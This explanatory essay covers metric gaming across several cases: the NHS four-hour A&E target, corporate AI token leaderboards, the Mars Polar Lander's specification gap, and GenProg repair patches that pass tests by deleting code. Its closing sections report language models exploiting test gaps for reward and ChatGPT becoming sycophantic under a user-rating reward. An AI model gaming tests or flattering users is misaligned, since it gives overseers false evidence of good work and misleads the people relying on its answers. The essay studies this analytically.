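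| Death within a year | 9.0% of patients | −3% | −6% to 0% |

The extra admissions look like gaming, because total days in hospital and the number of procedures did not detectably rise. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of these admissions were "placeholders" used to end the measured wait. The government still paid for them, and they account for most of the extra cost.

The fall in deaths within 30 days is large and statistically clear. The effect after a year is much less certain, and the data are only just compatible with no effect. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the journal version, keeps the estimates of 21 minutes and 14 per cent.

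The uncertainty about the first year affects the totals that people quote. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the benefit at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The 2019 paper estimates that 17,800 patients survived for at least 30 days because of the target. It divides the extra $129 per patient by the 0.3-point fall in deaths within a year to get a cost of $43,000 for each year of life gained. That is close to the upper limit of what the NHS normally pays for a treatment, and the cost would be much higher if the true one-year effect were much smaller.

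### Could the fall in deaths be an illusion?

The result depends heavily on which patients staff hurried. If they moved stable patients out before four hours and kept the most unstable ones longer, the patients leaving before the deadline would have a low death rate because they were healthier to begin with. The method would wrongly attribute that low rate to the deadline.

Gruber and colleagues assume that, among patients who would otherwise have stayed equally long, those whom staff hurried were similar to those whom they did not. They tested this by comparing characteristics that doctors cannot change. The two groups matched on age, arrival by ambulance and the risk of death predicted from their records, but not on sex or previous illness. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the deadline look less beneficial than it was. Staff may still have chosen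 whom to hurry based on things missing from the records, but they had little opportunity to do so because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the deadline at any time and about as many doctors on duty.

Staff may also have taken time from other patients to get those near the deadline out in time. The records show some of this. When more patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours themselves waited longer, but those with simpler problems did not. The estimates therefore probably don't omit a large loss elsewhere in the department. They do omit any harm to patients on the wards, where the extra admissions took up beds.

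Shorter waits explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Across 36 diagnosis groups, the deadline shortened waits most for the sickest patients. Their death rates also fell most, although their admissions rose no more than other patients'. When wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. About 70 per cent of the reduction in deaths came from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need rapid treatment. Deaths from cancer, for which an hour in A&E should make little difference, did not change significantly.

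### Why a gamed target still did good

The easiest way to meet the deadline was often to do what the government wanted. Nearly half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, and most of the rest came from spending less time on treatment in A&E, which brought seriously ill patients to a specialist earlier. Admitting patients only to meet the deadline wasted money but did not usually harm them, whereas fake bank accounts were of no use to customers.

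The deadline also seems to have drawn little effort away from unmeasured work, the danger Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The number of treatments in A&E did not detectably fall, and fewer patients died. At the eye hospital, by contrast, measured work displaced follow-up care, and patients who needed that care risked losing their sight.

Doctors presumably wanted to save lives before the 2004 target, so it is odd that they needed a deadline. Gruber and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have known which patients would benefit most from speed, or may have given too little weight to patients' interests. Many diagnoses in an emergency department are still uncertain, so hurrying everyone also helps the patients whose danger nobody has yet recognised.

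The study estimates what would happen if the deadline disappeared while staff, computers and budgets stayed the same. It does not measure the full effect of introducing the target, which also brought in more staff and patient-tracking systems. It also does not show that three hours would be better than four. An emergency medicine briefing published by PoliticsHome describes the British evidence on such targets as limited, but cites several Australian studies that also found fewer deaths after hospitals introduced a target.

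### The target in 2026

The NHS last met the 95 per cent standard in 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the share of patients leaving within four hours fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and had recovered to only 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. The standard is still 95 per cent, but since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets. The latest is 85 per cent by 2028–29.

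Officials still judge emergency departments by the four-hour measure. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced that more patients than ever had left A&E within four hours, and the Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, praised staff for it. The total was 5.46 million out of 7.27 million attendances, or 75 per cent, and it was a record partly because attendances were also at a record high.

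The target's main weakness is that it gives a hospital no further reason to hurry once a patient has stayed for four hours. This matters more than it did in 2012, because a quarter of patients now stay longer than that. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. These patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, though they may have been sicker when they arrived. The national percentage also combines major departments with minor injury units, which perform much better. A trust could therefore raise its figure by treating sprained ankles faster, even if its sickest patients still waited in a corridor.

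The target's critics have had a reasonable case for changing it. When NHS England reviewed the standard, the King's Fund noted that doctors now investigate and treat some patients at length in A&E and then send them home, when they would once have admitted them overnight. A strict deadline could lead doctors to admit such patients unnecessarily. But the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned the government to think carefully before changing a target that appeared to save lives. In 2017, Boyle and Higginson had opposed scrapping it because they saw no realistic alternative for keeping patients moving through departments.

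Higginson, now president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, has recently warned about much longer waits. *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026) quotes him as saying that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026. NHS England plans to use stronger accountability and financial incentives to speed up improvement. The National Audit Office doubts that A&E departments can solve the problem alone, because they cannot move patients to wards that have no free beds. It wants hospitals to discharge patients sooner and officials to monitor patients' experience routinely. It also found too little national information on whether patients get the right treatment at the right time after admission, when the four-hour clock has already stopped.

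## Staff rankings by AI token use in 2026

In early 2026 several American technology companies ranked employees internally by how much AI they used. Employees gamed these rankings, as English hospitals had gamed the four-hour target, even though most of the rankings had no stated reward or penalty and hospital managers could lose their jobs over the target. Employees ran AI programs on pointless tasks to raise their numbers, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". By June some of the same companies were limiting their staff's AI use.

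### What a token count measures

A token is a small piece of text, about three-quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). AI companies count and bill usage by the tokens a model reads and writes. A question of one or two sentences takes about 30. A coding agent, an AI program that works through a programming task in many steps, takes far more, because at each step it resends the earlier steps to the model. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found that the median request from agents at the software company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. A high count can come from a hard problem or from an agent that someone left running for no reason.

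Managers wanted higher usage because many programmers were reluctant to use AI. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies software teams, had found that about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI output little or not at all. Conaway (2026) writes in DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that some technology leaders believed their companies had to force a change of habits to survive.

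Some executives went further and treated spending on tokens as a sign of a good engineer. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) quotes two of them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that is accurate, an average engineer who spent as much might not produce as much.

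### Meta's "Token Legends"

A Meta employee built the best-known ranking from company data and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees and showed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, which Munis calculates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

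At that price, the whole company's usage would have cost about $300 million. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and guesses that Meta paid more than $100 million after discounts. The estimates vary widely because outsiders don't know the discount or the mix of models.

The evidence of what employees did to raise their numbers comes mainly from anonymous interviews. A few Meta engineers told Orosz that many colleagues were running agents that used enormous numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that anyone could see this by looking up their prompts. One also linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. These accounts are credible descriptions of what some people did, but they are not enough to determine what share of the 60 trillion tokens was wasted.

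Meta did not officially reward a high place in the ranking. But it had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January it changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers much larger bonuses. Impact is hard to demonstrate, and the ranking gave employees a public number that looked like evidence of it.

Claudeonomics closed two days after the news site The Information reported on it in April. According to its closing notice, it closed because data had leaked. Meta said the employee had taken it down voluntarily, without being asked by the company, but Orosz writes that Meta shut it down after a backlash on social media.

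### Pressure without a formal reward

Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's developer platform. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Amazon later said a group of employees had built it to show how AI could speed up their work, and that it was "not a formal or approved tool". But management had set an official target for more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI each week. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that some staff used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks.

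Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched the counts anyway, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. They had some reason to think so. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they were not using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* adds that management told them this during a performance review.

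If that account is accurate, Amazon's assurance covered less than it seemed to. A manager could ignore the token count and still criticise someone for low usage, and the easiest way to answer that criticism was to raise the count. Enjoyment was a motive as well as fear. The same employee called automating the prompts "the most fun I've had at work".

An engineer at Microsoft, which had run a ranking since January, told Orosz that they did not care about reaching the top. They were fairly new, worried about their job, and did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". So they asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long. They also had it build prototypes of features they did not intend to work on, and used an agent for jobs they could have done faster by hand. This is one anonymous account, but it is specific, and the engineer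 had little to gain by inventing it.

Salesforce came closer to a formal requirement. An engineer there described a widget that compared each person's spending with an expected minimum, then $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could also look up any colleague's spending. Some had AI build projects unrelated to their work. Others found out the average and aimed slightly above it. If enough people do that, the average rises and everyone must spend more to stay above it, much as false sales at Wells Fargo raised the next year's goals.

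Such weak incentives had a strong effect because gaming a token count takes almost no effort and costs the employee almost nothing. An employee can start an automated agent and leave it running while the employer pays for the tokens. At Safelite, by contrast, a fitter who did a bad job had to buy the replacement glass himself.

The evidence shows that people will game a measure even when no reward has been announced. But employees at all these companies had reason to think that low usage might count against them, so these cases do not show that people would do the same with nothing at stake.

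Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". He said the ranking was well intentioned but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In its official announcement, Amazon said KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Both explanations could be true, since a ranking can first persuade people to try a tool and then lead them to use it wastefully.

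### Was more usage the goal?

One long-serving Meta engineer had a different theory. The engineer believed that Meta wanted the usage itself, "even if no one said it out loud", because records of employees working with AI could help train the company's next coding model. If so, the ranking rewarded what Meta wanted, and the case belongs with Kerr's hypocrisy or Beer's maxim.

Meta did later steer employees towards its own coding assistant, MetaCode, and had engineers create coding tasks as training data for it, according to The Decoder. But the theory is one person's guess, and Meta says an employee built the ranking independently. The theory also fits poorly with the waste, because pointless prompts are bad examples of how programmers work.

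There is a better case for wanting more usage as a first step. Conaway argues that a team cannot benefit from AI until its members have tried it, that a ranking can get hesitant developers to experiment, and that it can identify heavy users whose methods are worth teaching. At a company where few people have tried the tools, the easiest way to raise the count may well be to try them on real work. Once most people use them every day, managers learn very little from a higher count. A usage target could therefore make sense for a few months and then need replacing, like the recommender's objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

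SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, quotes the analyst Jake Paul, who makes a similar distinction. He says that whether employees use AI is a question about adoption, while tokens per quarter is a measure of performance. He warns that an informal ranking can soon become a criterion in performance reviews.

Conaway concludes that the harm from these rankings largely outweighs the benefit. Besides wasted money, he mentions stress, poorly reviewed code and developers who keep their best prompts secret so colleagues cannot overtake them. Much of this comes from press reports and commentary, not from DORA's own measurements.

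Shopify, which runs software for online shops, seems to have avoided the worst of this. In 2025 it had a ranking, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, openly celebrated the heaviest users. But he also asked them what they were using the tokens for, so anyone wasting them would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also began cutting off access when a person's daily spending jumped, until they confirmed that the spending was intentional. Thawar told Orosz that this caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. Most of the evidence of success comes from Thawar himself, but the explanation is plausible because somebody was looking at the work behind the number.

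### What the tokens produced

Uber ranked teams by their total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months (Angelo, 2026). Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the spending with an increase in useful features for customers. The overrun is evidence of a bad forecast at least as much as of waste. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

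Better evidence comes from JetBrains, where Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared each engineer's weekly token use with the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) the engineer made that week. When engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 per cent more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. The same people tended to be the heaviest users throughout, so a ranking by token use would mostly have identified people who habitually work through agents.

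Tokens that do not lead to more commits are not necessarily wasted. In a separate company survey, technical staff reported in almost nine out of ten assessments of an agent that they had also used it for tasks other than writing code, such as research or planning. Commit counts do not measure that work, nor do they measure quality. Engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the study cannot show what would happen if a manager made them use more. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token counts only to track resources, if at all. They note that reports of employees inflating their usage remain anecdotal.

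### From minimum spending to maximum spending

In June an Uber spokesperson confirmed that the company now limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Meta told about 6,000 employees that it was building a system to track spending in real time, set budgets and limit token use (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use*, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T and Walmart among other companies imposing limits.

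The amounts that companies and executives have treated as normal differ enormously:

| Spending on AI | Per person per month |
|---|---|
| Salesforce's expected minimum for two tools | $170 |
| Salesforce's former maximum for the same tools, which staff could override | $420 |
| Uber's cap | $1,500 for each tool |
| Spending at the heaviest-using firms, according to Constantin | $7,500 |
| Huang's figure for an engineer on $500,000 a year | about $20,800 |

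A cap removes the reason to inflate usage and doesn't affect people who spend well below it, but it can cause underuse among the heaviest users. An engineer who reaches the limit on the 20th of the month loses the tool until the next month, even for a task on which it would save days. She may switch to another tool, since Uber's cap applies to each one separately. A colleague who reached the limit by leaving an agent running overnight faces the same restriction. It is still unknown how often caps prevent useful work.

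Simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) suggest that no single limit on token spending suits every project. The cheapest teams often spent more than half as much on tokens as on developers when work moved fast, agents were capable and bugs did little damage, and often less than half in the opposite conditions. High spending was still a poor sign of efficiency, because token costs were highest relative to developer costs when the simulated agents were weak, and in most of those scenarios a team without agents would have been cheaper.

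Limiting tokens instead of money can raise the bill. In an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe, removing 38 per cent of the tokens in an agent's tool output increased the cost by almost 7 per cent, because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing. Uber's cap is in dollars, which avoids this problem.

By August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, was emphasising a lower cost per token. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. Naga attributed the savings to efficiency and not to restricted access, although Uber had confirmed its caps two months earlier. He did not say whether total usage had risen or fallen. Cost per token is a weak measure of waste, because it falls whenever people add enough cheap tokens, even if those tokens are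 unnecessary.

The obvious alternative is to measure output. Amazon has reportedly turned to "normalised deployments", a measure based on software releases, according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which one company told its programmers to double the number of changes they merged into its software. The number slightly more than doubled, while the company's spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. Neither figure measures what the extra changes were worth, so the two together can't establish whether the extra spending was worthwhile.

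## Software that meets its specification and fails its purpose

The employees who ran pointless AI jobs had a reason to raise their token counts, but an ordinary program has no incentives and carries out its instructions whatever the result. If it meets its specification and still does harm, people left something out of the specification.

Engineers verify software by checking whether the program meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification meets the need. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 summary of verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?"

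The distinction is easy to lose in practice. Course slides from UC Irvine take a more formal pair of definitions from the same article by Boehm, in which validation means evaluating the finished software "to ensure compliance with software requirements". A team could validate its software in that sense without asking whether the requirements were right.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, but it never resumed contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to a few lines of software written by the contractor, Lockheed Martin.

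Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that came on when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore shut them down as soon as any one sensor came on.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement could briefly switch on a sensor. Engineers knew this from tests, in which the false signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive "on" readings as touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always register as a landing, one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would, and anything in between depended on the timing of the readings.

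Under the system requirements, the lander would start reading its sensors before it entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. As a safeguard, the software was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. When engineers wrote the software requirements based on these system requirements, they left out this safeguard and kept the rest.

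JPL's board worked out what the resulting code would do:

1. A leg unfolds, and its sensor reads "on" twice in a row. The program records a touchdown for that leg.
2. The leg settles and the sensor goes off, but the program keeps the record.
3. About a minute later the lander reaches 40 metres, and the program checks for faulty sensors by looking for any that are on. This one is off, so it passes.
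4. The program now has a healthy sensor, a recorded touchdown and permission to act, so it shuts down the engines.

The lander would then have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour. Engineers corrected the software for the next lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line that clears the old record.

The faulty code arguably met the software requirements. They called for a landing signal after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor, but did not require the readings to be recent. Even including the missing sentence might not have prevented the error, because it did not mention false signals. A programmer could have thought he was obeying it as long as the engines kept running above 40 metres, which they did.

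### Why the tests missed it

The tests checked the stated requirements, so they had the same gap. Testers simulated a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. But the testers never simulated a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

The people who wrote the code did not know about the false signal. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed it, and two weeks later a group met to review the touchdown software, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. No one changed the requirements in response to the test results.

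A test of the whole spacecraft on 4 June 1998 could have exposed the error. Technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of a mistake in a wiring drawing, and the software received nothing from them. The technicians corrected the wiring, pushed up on the footpads and confirmed that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) advises engineers to repeat a test after any such correction unless they have a clear reason not to.

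The people who built the lander had an incentive to save money, because they had to deliver it for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was itself cheap. The board does not say that anyone skipped the second leg test to save money, but a tight budget makes repeating a test less attractive.

JPL had one more chance to find the error after it lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. More than 50 senior experts listed what could go wrong during the landing, including a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The error came to light only after the lander was lost too, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let go. To his surprise, the engines later shut down before the simulated landing.

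The board also found a similar mistake elsewhere in the software. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if it went too long without a command from Earth. After landing, however, the program would not start counting that time until a first command had arrived. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, and this part of the program would never have switched receivers. The tests missed this because testers always sent the lander some commands after the simulated landing to set up the fault.

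### A probable cause, not an observed one

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board inferred from the code and from tests of the legs that an early engine shutdown caused the loss. In the most realistic tests, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg produced a false signal that would have stopped the engines.

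The board had "little doubt" about the cause, provided that the lander was still working when its final descent began. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures that the board considered plausible, including a loss of control and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. The touchdown software cannot explain the loss of two small probes that travelled with the lander, and the board found no probable cause for that loss. Whatever happened that day, the software contained an error that would probably have destroyed any lander that descended to 40 metres.

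### Recording the reason for a requirement

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson examined five spacecraft losses and failures from 1996 to 1999. She argues that almost all software-related accidents in aerospace involve flawed requirements or a misunderstanding of what the software should do. One of the five was the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function that had no use after lift-off. During the flight, this function received a value that its designers had not expected. The main and backup computers both shut down, as their designers had intended for a hardware fault, and the rocket broke up.

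Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that affected safety arose because the written requirements differed from what the system needed, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. The study covers only two projects, but its findings do not depend on which accidents an author chooses to discuss.

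Some of Leveson's cases fit her argument less well than others. In one, an engineer entered a wrong constant into the software of a Titan rocket. In another, according to the official account, a file for the Mars Climate Orbiter contained English units although the specification required metric ones. Better verification should have caught both mistakes. "Almost all" is therefore probably too strong, unless "misunderstanding" has a very broad meaning.

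She gives a convincing reason why requirements so often have gaps. Industry standards and habits often discourage statements about what software must *not* do, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander touches the ground". As a result, specifications describe normal operation well but cover little else.

Her remedy is to record why each requirement exists. Her chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes an "intent specification", which arranges a project's documents in seven levels. The upper levels contain the management plans and the system's goals, and the lower ones contain the code and the records of its use. Each level records what engineers decided and why, and links between levels let a reader trace a design feature back to its purpose.

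Leveson's main example is a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its specification states the goal of detecting potential collisions and also lists hazards that the system itself could create, such as sending an aircraft into the ground or interfering with another warning system. An instruction to descend could achieve the goal and still kill everyone on board, so the designers need to specify the hazards as well as the goal.

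An intent specification for the Mars lander might have included the requirement to ignore all readings taken above 40 metres *because unfolding legs can produce a false touchdown signal*. A programmer who knew the reason would have had a good chance of seeing that a stored reading was as dangerous as a new one.

Recording the reason for a requirement works only if somebody knows the reason and keeps the record up to date. The lander's requirement dates from September 1996, nine months before the leg test that showed the false signal. An intent specification makes information easier to find, but Leveson points out that it contains none that a detailed ordinary specification would lack. *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, by Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, applies the method to control software for a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.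 It shows that the method is practical, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

### Searching for a patch that passes

Automatic program repair tools search for a change that will fix a faulty program. GenProg, an influential example, starts with the program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It produces many variants by copying and deleting existing lines of code, favours those that pass more tests, and accepts a variant that passes them all. The tests serve as the specification, and the number passed measures how well a variant meets it.

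In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large, real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the 414 patches behind that claim:

| | Patches | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 | 18 |
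| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Mistakes in the testing let through the 304 patches that did not really pass. In libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, most test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. This let through 137 patches. The other 167 were for the programming language PHP. The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. If a patch made PHP crash, the test script could crash too, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

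Better test scripts would have stopped those 304 patches, but another 105 passed every test properly and were still wrong. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making the program leave a function early. Often a single test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made that test pass. Some patches for libtiff deleted a faulty safety check and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Others left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing a file.

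A small invented example shows how this happens. A bank's program should refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance. By mistake, it also refuses a withdrawal *equal* to the balance. The bank has two tests, and the third row below is a case that nobody thought to test:

| Case | Faulty program | Check deleted | Check corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw 30 from 100 | Pays, correctly | Pays, correctly | Pays, correctly |
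| Withdraw 50 from 50 | Refuses, wrongly | Pays, correctly | Pays, correctly |
| Withdraw 100 from 20 (no test) | Refuses, correctly | Pays, wrongly | Refuses, correctly |

Deleting the check passes both tests but lets customers take money they do not have. The right repair is to change "greater than or equal to" to "greater than". GenProg cannot edit part of a line, so it could make that repair only if the correct line already existed elsewhere in the program, whereas it can always delete the check.

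### A tool that only deletes

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, forces the program always to take the same branch at a decision, or makes a function end early. They compared it with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, on the same set of defects:

| Tool | Defects with a patch that passed | Defects with a correct patch |
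|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair (24 defects only) | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the earlier tools, although it had fewer than 1,700 possible patches to try for each defect and they appear to have had tens of thousands. So passing the tests was poor evidence that a tool could repair programs. Kali's patches still had some use, because they often showed a programmer where the fault was.

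The comparison is somewhat unfair to all four tools, because 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs. The results might also be better for programs with more thorough tests. But GenProg's developers had chosen these programs as a realistic sample, and a separate study of Java programs, which Qi and colleagues cite, had similar results. Its researchers examined by hand 42 patches that passed the tests and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

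Adding tests did not make GenProg produce better repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. They added two more tests to rule those out, and GenProg then found no patches at all. The better tests were still useful, since having no patch is better than having one that opens a security hole. But they could not help when GenProg had no way of making a correct repair, or no efficient way of finding one.

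Tools that used more information about what programmers wanted did better. Prophet, which learned from successful human patches, correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects. ClearView, which observed how a program normally behaved, blocked attacks on 9 of 10 security flaws in the Firefox browser. A hostile team of testers also tried the patched browser on 57 harmless web pages that ClearView had not seen before, and it handled all of them correctly. A patch that removed a feature might well have failed this test.

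### Why a search is more dangerous than a literal program

The gap in the lander's specification mattered only because some false signals happened to last at least 10 milliseconds. If they had all been shorter, the lander could have landed safely with the same code. The software did nothing to make the longer signals more likely.

An automatic search makes bad outcomes more likely because it accepts any change that passes the tests. Suppose a tool can make 10,000 different changes to a program, of which one is correct and 20 are wrong but pass every test. If the tool tries them in random order and stops at the first that passes, it will choose a wrong one 20 times out of 21. A programmer who understands the feature and wants it to work would seldom write any of those 20. Qi and colleagues similarly say that tests can be good enough for human developers but too weak for an automatic tool.

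GenProg has no desires, and neither did the lander, but GenProg's rule for choosing patches works like an incentive. It can damage any behaviour that the tests don't check without lowering its score, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot gives up whatever its objective omits. A literal program can run for years without reaching a gap in its specification, whereas a search tries thousands of changes and keeps those that pass the tests, including any that exploit a gap. Language models that write code can exploit the same gaps when training rewards them for passing tests.

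### What a proof guarantees

A test checks a program on one case at a time. In lecture notes for MIT students, Leveson (1999) explains that a formal specification, written in a precisely defined language, makes it possible to prove mathematically that a program agrees with it. If sound, such a proof can rule out violations of the specification for every possible input, including those no tester would think of.

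But someone still has to decide what theorem to prove. For the bank's program, a reasonable first attempt might be: "For any withdrawal no larger than the balance, the new balance equals the old balance minus the withdrawal." The program with the deleted check satisfies this theorem. The theorem does not cover larger withdrawals, so it has the same gap as the tests.

Requiring the program to refuse withdrawals larger than the balance closes this gap but leaves another. A withdrawal of −50 is smaller than any positive balance, so the theorem requires the program to add 50 to the account. A programmer might have noticed that this was absurd, but a proof would confirm that the program always adds the money.

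For a machine like the lander, the theorem also depends on assumptions about the physical world. Suppose engineers had tried to prove that the engines never stop before a leg touches the ground. They could have proved this for the faulty code by assuming that a sensor comes on only when its leg is on the ground. If they had allowed for false signals while the legs unfolded, the proof would have failed, and the failure could have led them to the missing line. Formal methods might therefore have saved the lander, but only if the people writing the theorem had known about the leg tests.

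A blog post by egdaylight quotes Leveson's more sceptical view that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and traces similar concerns to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness*. Leveson is right about what a proof establishes, but she undervalues the work of preparing one, which forces engineers to write down assumptions that others can question. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, she expects expert reviewers to find most of the safety-related errors in specifications. That depends on the right experts taking part, and the lander's sensor engineer was not at the code review.

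## User ratings and a personality reward in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT by scoring their answers, much as GenProg scored its patches by the tests they passed. No set of tests can determine whether a conversational reply is good, so the company combines several scores. Twice within about a year, one of those scores helped change the chatbot's behaviour in a way OpenAI did not want. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users, and from November 2025 it mentioned goblins more and more often.

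### How several rewards become one

Chat models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers want many things from an answer, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written principles, and approval from users.

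Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, set out the standard way to combine such signals. Each answer receives a weighted sum of its scores,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The training program then subtracts the average R of all the answers to the same prompt from each answer's R and divides the result by the standard deviation of those R values. Training makes answers with above-average R more likely and the rest less likely.

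The sum doesn't show which signals the points came from. With equal weights, a correct answer that users dislike can score the same as a wrong answer that they like. Developers have to tune the weights by hand, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep any one signal from dominating the rest.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main reward has a weight of 1.

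| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

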